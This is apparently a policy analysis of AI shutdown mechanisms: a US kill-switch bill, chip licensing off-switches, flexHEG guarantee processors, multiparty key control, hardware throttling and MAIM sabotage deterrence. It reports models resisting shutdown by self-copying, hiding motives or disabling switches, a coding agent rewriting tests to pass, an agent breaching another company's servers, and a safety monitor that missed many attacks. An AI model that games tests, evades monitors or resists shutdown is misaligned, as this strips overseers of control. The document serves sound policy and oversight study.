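Models with downloadable weights are a larger gap. A developer that only publishes weights offers no hosted service, so it appears to fall outside the bill. DHS would have to consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions, but even if the new definitions covered these developers, a shutdown duty would achieve little because they can't recall or control copies on other people's computers. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, faced the same problem and limited its shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled.

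### What the companies would have to be able to do

Lieu's bill would make only some controls compulsory. A company would have to be able to stop processing requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. DHS would only have to consider gentler measures, including throttling, switching off a single capability and moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup. Lieu's announcement, however, lists throttling as a requirement.

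Anyone who hosts a model can already do much of this. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in June without a law of this kind. But Bhargava says the functions are costly to build and some existing products lack them. According to Axios, a strong AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one won't shut it down. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product, blocks the credentials that an AI agent needs for its task. The customer can use it on a single request or an entire company account.

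Bhargava says some customers now ask for such functions in their contracts. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, is optimistic about this and argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win business from those who can't. He may be right, but if customers will pay for an off-switch, Congress has less reason to require one. The better argument for a law is that it would protect people outside the contract. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer in OpenAI's test and had no way to negotiate for an off-switch.

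The draft does little to ensure that off-switches keep working. It doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is generous, because a defect in an off-switch may first be discovered in an emergency. DHS would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the deadline is 180 days after enactment, three months later than the deadline for the binding rules.

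### When the government could order a shutdown

Lieu's announcement describes a power over any AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. The draft is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
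- a system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and thereby kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Loss of control does not require a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that quietly rewrites a test so that its own program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and a determined official could probably find a similar case at any large developer. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

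Yet the same power might not cover either of the two events the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill. By the sponsors' own account, the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic in June because of what its models could do, and a dangerous ability is not an incident. The bill may also exclude the Hugging Face case, because it exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Even if an agent inside another company's servers has left the test, the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology in question to others, and OpenAI was not yet offering this model to anyone. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) also concluded that the mechanism would not stop a product in testing.

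A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would come closer. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Commerce could then act on an unreleased model before it did any harm. But officials would have to predict the risk, often from the developer's own evidence, and a company would find it harder to refute a prediction than to show that an incident never happened.

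### Appeals, abuse and customers left offline

A company that receives an order under Lieu's bill must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. Preserving the weights lets the company restart the model later. DHS would check compliance through audits or inspections and report to Congress. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 days of income from the technology for a company at the revenue threshold. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

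The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the request is refused. The order stays in effect in the meantime, so a developer that objects at once may spend most of a week offline waiting for the same official who issued the order. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for orders and gives customers no right to appeal.

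These terms leave room for abuse. An administration with a grudge against a developer could use a minor loss-of-control incident as a pretext to act, and the developer would lose revenue and customers even if it eventually won in court. The sponsors can answer that the government already has such power in a cruder form. In June it used an export law that Lieu's office calls an awkward fit, whereas the bill would require consultation, a proportionate response and judicial review. But the bill doesn't repeal the export power, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one. An expiry date on every order would be an easy improvement, and some proposals go further and divide control of the switch among several parties.

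TechRepublic warns that a sudden shutdown could also interrupt businesses that rely on the model, unless they keep an alternative ready. Businesses need a fallback for any outage, but a government order could cut off every customer of a model at once, leaving them all looking for a replacement at the same time. The draft directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to an earlier version, which would help only if that version didn't share the fault that prompted the order.

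### Where the bill stands

In late October the bill had 12 cosponsors (ten Democrats and two Republicans) and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. His influence grew on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership.

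Democrats will control the next Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill-switch requirement among the proposals in circulation, but reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should include. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though support may fall once people hear what it costs.

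Lawmakers also disagree about who should press the switch. Kennedy would leave that to the companies. This removes the danger of a vindictive official, but a company would have to judge its own product while losing money for every hour it is off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, Crowell & Moring write. Removing an off-switch could then be a crime, which would be close to the reverse of a capability ban.

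### Systems that resist

All these bills rely on the switch working when someone presses it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a capable model may know that people can switch it off and try to prevent this by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Models have already tried all three. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which backs Lieu's bill, refers to similar attempts in controlled tests. Such tests show that models sometimes try, but not that they would succeed against a company's real defences.

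Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of those defences, an automated monitor, by running 40 simulated attacks past it ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would get away with ordinary misbehaviour. But they suggest that an off-switch will sometimes be used too late if its use depends on someone noticing a problem.

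Resistance is a reason to doubt software switches, but not to ban them. If anything, it is a reason to have more than one way of stopping a system, including some that the model can't reach. Opponents of a broad ban also conclude from it that governments should be able to intervene before a dangerous model exists, and that some of the controls should be in the chips.

### Keeping a halt possible

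Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, argued in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that governments should build the capacity for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. Lieu's bill is about stopping one company's product, whereas a coordinated halt would restrain all the leading developers in several countries at once, because a state that stops alone may fall behind its rivals.

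*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) outlines a system in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce the limit, they would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and let other states verify these measures. Existing models could go on running as long as they were not catastrophically dangerous, so most businesses would keep the services they already use.

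The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it isn't enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

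Barnett has since argued that governments can lose this option without deciding to give it up. He describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how easily governments could recover from each. He considers four reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. He thinks recovery from the remaining five would be almost impossible. These include the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods, since researchers can't unlearn a better method.

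His figures on training methods support the argument but also show how uncertain it is. Published estimates of the yearly drop in the computing needed to reach a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a model needs 100,000 GPUs today and the length of the training run stays the same, at the slow rate it would need about 11,000 GPUs after two years, which would be hard to hide. At the fast rate it would need about 28, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them.

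Barnett concedes that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning is flawed because it would support acting early at any date. It still has some force, because one can want the option to halt AI later without believing that a halt is justified now. How much a government should give up for that option depends on how likely it thinks it is to need a halt, and on whether it trusts its successors with the means to impose one.

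He calls the present costs relatively small, but some would fall heavily on particular people. He suggests that governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting in the cloud, where a supplier can cut them off. He also suggests requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function. Such a chip has a kill switch in the strict sense, so a capability ban would forbid one of his main recommendations. NVIDIA asked governments not to require this kind of switch, which also resembles the "geofencing mechanism" named in the June amendment to the Chip Security Act.

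Cooperating states could manage without kill switches. Barnett notes that, as a last resort, they could power down their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm the shutdown. This works only for chips that inspectors can find and whose owners agree to inspection.

### A chip that needs permission

A smuggled AI chip may be in an unknown building with no internet connection, so its off-switch can't depend on receiving a signal to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps giving it permission to run. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips in 2024. Petrie adds a way to build the permission check into thousands of small circuits across the chip, which he calls security blocks.

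Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
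4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. If it reaches zero before another licence arrives, the block stops its part of the chip.

The fresh number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of those already used is roughly 1 in 10²⁵.

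Each block controls a small but essential circuit, such as one that does addition or one that sends data left or right. If even a few of these circuits fail, the chip's calculations will be wrong. A smuggler would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them, and most tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the features on a modern AI chip. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

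The extra circuitry is small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. This percentage doesn't measure the added cost. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that the leading chip designers would have to do substantial work to fit them in.

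He would also put several designs on one chip in case somebody breaks the cryptography. In one design, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals the 50 that the block requests. After 100 licences, roughly five years' supply at one or two a month, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits. To forge the next licence, the eavesdropper would typically have to guess the 25 requested bits they don't know, which takes up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, attempts. If the block makes each attempt take a second, trying every combination would take about a year for one block.

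### Stolen keys and missing licences

NVIDIA objected to kill switches because somebody might steal the key and disable every chip. In Petrie's design, a thief with the signing key could only keep chips running. That would badly undermine export controls, but it would not shut down a hospital's data centre. The damage would also be hard to repair, because the matching public key is fixed in the circuit. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys so that a theft affects only one batch.

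An attacker who wants to stop the chips would have to destroy the key. If every copy were lost, the chips that depend on it would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy could be stolen. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate users from using the chips. Petrie thinks designers can control that risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip.

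A more ordinary danger is losing contact with the authoriser. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. But a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it powers on, so a storm that cut both electricity and communications would leave a data centre without permission to use its working chips, even if it had renewed its licences that morning. Operators of critical services would presumably want an exemption or an authoriser on site, and smugglers could try to exploit either.

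Petrie leaves open who would authorise the chips, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an agreement as possibilities. The choice matters because the authority could easily abuse its power. Under Lieu's bill, an official who wants to stop a system must issue an order that the company can challenge in court. A licensing authority could instead stop every chip it covers by letting the licences expire, and it might blame a backlog. Lawyers could then argue over whether an expired licence counts as an override. A licensing law would need deadlines for renewal and a right to challenge a delay.

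### How long it would take

None of this would help soon. Ansari rated the mechanisms a treaty would most need as the least mature, and the timetable he cites for a computation meter totals five and a half to eight years. Petrie gives no date for his design but says that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older chips takes even longer.

He cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain day, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months. The old chips would still have as much computing power as on the first day, though, and Barnett warns that a large enough quantity of untracked chips can defeat a halt however small its share. Better training methods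 would meanwhile let the owners of the old chips do more with them.

Petrie's earlier design could be ready sooner. It puts the licence check in firmware and uses security hardware that AI chips already have, which he considers the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch. But it has single points of failure that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might exploit, so he later proposed thousands of separate blocks.

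## The case for off-switches under shared control

A licensing authority could stop chips by leaving requests unanswered, and under Lieu's bill one cabinet secretary could order a model switched off. Advocates of shared control would keep such powers but require several parties, perhaps governments, regulators or an international body, to agree before disabling someone else's AI system, and to follow rules published in advance. This is in effect a use ban with an exception. It rules out a full capability ban, because the parties need a way to stop the system when they agree.

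Sharing control of a kill switch partly answers two objections to having one. A thief would have to steal several keys, and a foreign buyer who distrusts the US government would know that it could not use the switch without other governments' consent.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. Within one country, the rules and institution might be enough. For example, Congress could require a judge to countersign every shutdown order, and companies would mostly obey because courts can punish them. Courts have much less power over a government that ignores a treaty, so proposals for sharing control between rival states rely more on hardware.

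### A second processor beside the chip

One detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set the standard that nobody should be able to bypass the mechanism, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip permanently unusable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first part of a three-part study of the idea for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Petrie also designed the off-switch built from thousands of security blocks.

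FlexHEG adds a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip, a small computer that checks the chip's work against the agreed rules. Its design would be public, so that any government could look for backdoors. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips to keep the owner from interfering with them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see promise in placing the processor on the data path into and out of the AI chip, for instance in the network card. The processor would then depend less on what the AI chip reports about itself.

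Suppose a rule limits how much computing may go into one model. A large training run is spread over thousands of chips, and each chip on its own appears to be doing ordinary arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would therefore attach a log to the data that chips exchange. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and whenever the chip sends results to another chip, it also sends a log of the work done by each contributing chip. The log has to list every chip separately to avoid double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million chips the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

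An owner could try to split a forbidden run into several permitted ones and feed the results of each into the next as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying any data of unverified origin. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a run ten times the cap would take at least 30 months.

At the end of a run, the processor can issue a signed certificate that the run stayed within the limit. A rival government can check the certificate without seeing the model or its training data, which makes the arrangement easier to accept than visits from inspectors.

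The rules can cover only what a processor can measure. Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this usually excludes malicious use, because a search for security flaws looks the same on the chip whether the person running it wants to fix them or exploit them. FlexHEG is therefore much better suited to limiting the size of training runs than to stopping an agent that has broken into another company's servers, which would still require a human decision.

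### Who writes the rules

The rules are software, so whoever can update them controls the chips. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every guarantee processor holds the public keys of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. A new rule takes effect only if all of them sign it. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, so owners can't keep an old version that suits them better. If no new version arrives in time, the device locks. A majority of approvers can extend the current version, which prevents any one of them from locking every device by refusing to sign.

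This expiry date makes flexHEG an active control, like a chip licence that someone has to renew.

The power to extend a version also needs limits. If one signature were enough to extend it, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If extensions needed a majority and there were only three approvers, two of them could force concessions from the third by threatening to withhold an extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that can't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

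Aarne and Petrie also describe a less drastic fallback than locking. A chip whose rules had expired could still run any program in a small cluster, as well as models the approvers had already accepted as safe. A hospital would then keep its scan-reading service while the approvers argued about new training runs. They expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, which are the most likely to suffer from disagreements and faulty updates.

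### What happens when someone tampers

A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of interference that an inspector can find later. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient if the chips only have to provide proof of past use. If the chips also have to comply with rules in future, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when someone tampers with it, for example with a voltage surge. Otherwise an owner could break the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

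Permanent damage is a severe response to a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals but give no figure. The original memo suggested a fail-safe that would destroy the device if its internal power ran out, so a flat battery could ruin a working chip. An intruder who only wanted to disable a data centre might also trigger the response deliberately.

This automatic response is a passive limit rather than an override, but a capability ban could still forbid the circuit that carries it out.

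### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Under a verification-based agreement, the guarantee processors produce evidence but don't restrict what an owner runs. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing evidence, the others retaliate by other means, probably by abandoning the rules too. Under an enforcement-based agreement, which Aarne and Petrie call ruleset-based, the chips can't run forbidden work. A state can still leave by making chips without the mechanism, but this takes time, which gives the others a chance to react.

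Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement. If a state cheats on a verification-based agreement and the others notice, they can use their own chips to respond at once. But if a state secretly defeats an enforcement mechanism, its rivals' chips stay restricted while its own are not.

They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Each values the present balance at 1 and winning an AI race at V. An unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the power that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w. Keeping the agreement is better for both as long as

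V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With V at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds if w is below 74%. Quick detection keeps w close to 50% by limiting the cheater's head start, while a secret way around enforcement raises w. But if V is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. Nobody can measure V precisely enough to distinguish 1.5 from 2.

The model also sets the value of losing the race at zero, the same as a catastrophe, but a government might well prefer losing to a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5, the original limit of 74% drops to 61%, and the agreement looks more fragile than Aarne and Petrie suggest.

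An agreement based on verification would be compatible with a ban on kill switches, since its processors needn't be able to stop anything. But for the same reason, it can't deal with a smuggler who won't provide evidence. Aarne and Petrie would allow the parties to add "discretionary" controls, such as operating licences that the authorities can refuse to renew for missing chips. The parties would then need a rule for how many of them must agree to a stop.

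### Three keys out of five

Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can shut a system down. All the probabilities here are invented. When there is no good reason for a shutdown, each key-holder wrongly consents with probability 0.05. In a real emergency, each responds in time with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability that at least three consent is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

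where p is the probability that any one of them consents. This gives a wrongful shutdown 0.12% of the time and a successful shutdown in 99.1% of emergencies. A single key-holder would manage only 5% and 90%. The results also depend on how many must agree:

| Consents needed | Wrongful shutdown | Shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
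| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

These probabilities apply to a single request. A government that made an unjustified request every week would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once within a year, even if each vote were independent of the last.

Independence between the key-holders matters more. If three of the five are allies who always vote together, they decide every case. The wrongful-shutdown rate then returns to 5% and the success rate to 90%, as if one party held the switch.

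Shared pressure has a similar effect on parties who aren't allied. Suppose a panic or a powerful government puts pressure on everyone in one false alarm out of ten, and each key-holder wrongly consents half the time under that pressure but never otherwise. Each still errs in 5% of false alarms, but the errors now cluster in the same false alarms, and the wrongful-shutdown rate is also 5%. In emergencies, suppose a communications failure keeps all five from responding 8% of the time. Even if each key-holder still responds in 90% of emergencies overall, the switch works in only about 92% of them.

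The choice of key-holders matters as much as their number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a group of states making all the latest AI chips could require hardware for multiparty control and remote enforcement. The companies that dominate the supply chain are mostly in the United States and allied countries, so if five of these governments each held a key, a Chinese official might reasonably regard them as a single key-holder.

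It also matters whether the key holders vote to stop a system or to keep it running. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign each chip licence, so that a thief with one key can't license smuggled chips. But if every party has to sign, any one of them can stop the chip by not signing. Aarne and Petrie would instead accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip could be disabled only if all of them refused. This protects honest owners much better, but a thief with one state's key could keep smuggled chips running.

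### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Key-holders might agree more readily to a step that did less harm. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to slow AI work on a GPU while leaving the chip usable for other programs.

AI models move numbers back and forth between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits, so the design restricts that traffic. Three of its four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. One reduces the cache's usable size, another lengthens its response time, and the third limits how often it can deliver data. The fourth control limits access to the smaller memory inside each processing core. The two controls that need the most new storage elements would each add between 10,000 and 11,000, a negligible number for a modern GPU. No software on the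 machine could see or change the settings, so a model running there shouldn't be able to undo them.

A language model first reads its prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the controls affect these phases differently. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth reduced reading speed by 80%, so reading took five times as long, but it reduced writing speed by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced reading speed by 3% and writing speed by 80%. The slowest control needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take effect, which is 57 microseconds at the clock speed the paper gives, though the paper converts it to 50 milliseconds.

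Ma and Forzani also tested six programs that weren't language models, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The controls slowed most of these far less than they slowed language models. The exception was a wave simulation, which relies on the memory inside the cores and slowed more because the design restricted access to it. Switching off some of the cores instead slowed almost everything.

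These slowdowns come from a simulation of an NVIDIA A100, and nobody has reported building the controls into a chip. The six comparison programs were NVIDIA code samples with default settings, which may not represent a busy laboratory's workload. The controls would also slow a hospital's chatbot as much as a hacker's, because they affect useful and dangerous language models alike. An owner with enough unthrottled chips could make up the lost speed.

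Ma and Forzani leave open who or what should trigger the controls, but they mention an automatic detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. That authority could be a group of key-holders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes to a flexHEG chip could need different numbers of signatures. In the five-key example, any two holders might be allowed to slow a system, while stopping it would take four. The holders would then wrongly slow it 2.3% of the time and wrongly stop it 0.003% of the time. The higher error rate for slowing is tolerable if they can quickly reverse the decision. An 80% slowdown would still count as an override.

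### Trusting the maker

Shared keys offer little protection if the company that makes the guarantee processor can secretly bypass them. Besides checking finished chips for hidden circuits, states can reduce how much they need to trust any one maker. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could design the processor together, justify every design choice to each other, and place inspectors from each bloc in the factories.

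Two rival blocs that can't cooperate that closely could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie think that doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But the design would also give each bloc a new kill switch, because it could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that extra processors may increase the risk of sabotage. With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty or compromised processor could no longer lock the device, but the blocs would have to find a third maker they both trusted.

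The enclosure may be a bigger weakness. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably break into the best ones available today, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against states as an open problem. This is a serious gap because the scheme is mainly meant to bind states. To train a large model in secret, a government would have to break into many enclosures without anyone noticing, but breaking into one device might be enough to steal a finished model.

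### The chips already in use

FlexHEG would also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build it into all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network cards in existing machines could be faster, but an added part is easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one. The original memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The working prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures a chip's power consumption, far short of a full system.

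Until then, the parties would have to control older chips by controlling the buildings that house them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it feasible to gather most AI chips into monitored data centres, as Barnett proposes. Its proposed agreement would exempt clusters smaller than about 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. It is harder to show that no government is running a secret project on undeclared chips.

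Powering down declared chips, Barnett's last resort, needs no special mechanism. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could confirm the shutdown with cameras or by measuring the building's power use. Operators would have to keep AI chips apart from other computers, or a shutdown might disrupt unrelated services. The state that controls the building can still refuse to cut the power, however, so outsiders would share in the decision but could not carry it out themselves.

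### When one party says no

The key-holder most likely to oppose a shutdown is the government whose company runs the system. Under Aarne and Petrie's licensing rule, that government could keep licensing the company's chips no matter how dangerous the other key-holders thought they were. Aarne and Petrie's system for updating rules requires every approver to agree to a new restriction, so the approver most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone.

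Under majority voting, the switch can still work if one holder refuses, though less reliably. In the three-of-five example, if one holder never consents, the switch works in about 95% of emergencies. If two never consent, the figure falls to 73%, and if three refuse, the switch never works. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states, whose participation matters most, to insist on a veto that would let any one of them block a stop. Without it, the others could outvote them and, for example, slow down the type of chip they rely on.

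Shared control can also be too slow. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and governments rarely agree that quickly. Shared control suits a dispute over a months-long training run better than an attack already in progress. For fast emergencies, the operator would still need an off-switch it could use alone.

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. They don't expect blocs to use this power regularly, but it would let countries that had fallen behind press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM. Each bloc could then stop its rivals' chips on its own, which shared control was meant to prevent, and peace would depend on the threat of retaliation.

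## The case for keeping sabotage as a deterrent

Aarne and Petrie's blocs would restrain each other by threatening to withhold chip licences, but the hardware for that doesn't exist yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in March 2025 that great powers already have a cruder way to do it, because they can sabotage each other's AI projects. According to their theory, MAIM, the threat of sabotage can deter any state from racing alone to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument has four steps:

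1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state.
2. Rivals can see such a project while it is under way.
3. They can disable it before it succeeds.
4. A state that knows this will hold back.

The fear in the first step is mostly about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one, and the leading state might develop weapons that neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even a well-meaning state might lose control of its system, which would endanger its allies too.

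A government may act on this fear whether or not it is justified. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that foreign governments might be extremely concerned even while it remains deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage is technically possible. It considers how the United States could reassure them by showing restraint, which would reduce the motive for sabotage. But a promise made before a state becomes dominant may not bind it afterwards.

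For the second and third steps, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size of frontier projects, whose hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also consider security at most AI companies lax and the supply chain for the best chips fragile. A developer could fix some of this, but only with time and money it would rather spend on its models.

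The last step differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after an attack. Under MAIM, a state sabotages the project before it can become a threat, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear retaliation reliable. The comparison with Iran is a little too favourable to their case, though, because the main AI powers, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

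### From covert sabotage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for sabotage. A state would begin with covert operations that degrade a training run and could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out how much force it needs.

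To keep sabotage from escalating, supporters of this deterrent want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, discuss which projects would provoke an attack, and open data centres to some form of inspection. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

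In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military sites, and should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. NVIDIA's objection to kill switches applies here too, since criminals could exploit the same weaknesses that would allow sabotage.

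Covert sabotage can work as a warning only if the attacker lets the victim know, at least privately, who did it and why. Otherwise, a company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, and also that early attacks can serve as a message that a state has crossed a line, but an untraceable attack can hardly send that message.

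### When does the threat work?

Suppose that two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. All the values here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 6. A state that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, the danger and expense leave each with 2. In each cell, A's result comes first:

| No sabotage | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
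| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although they could have had 6.

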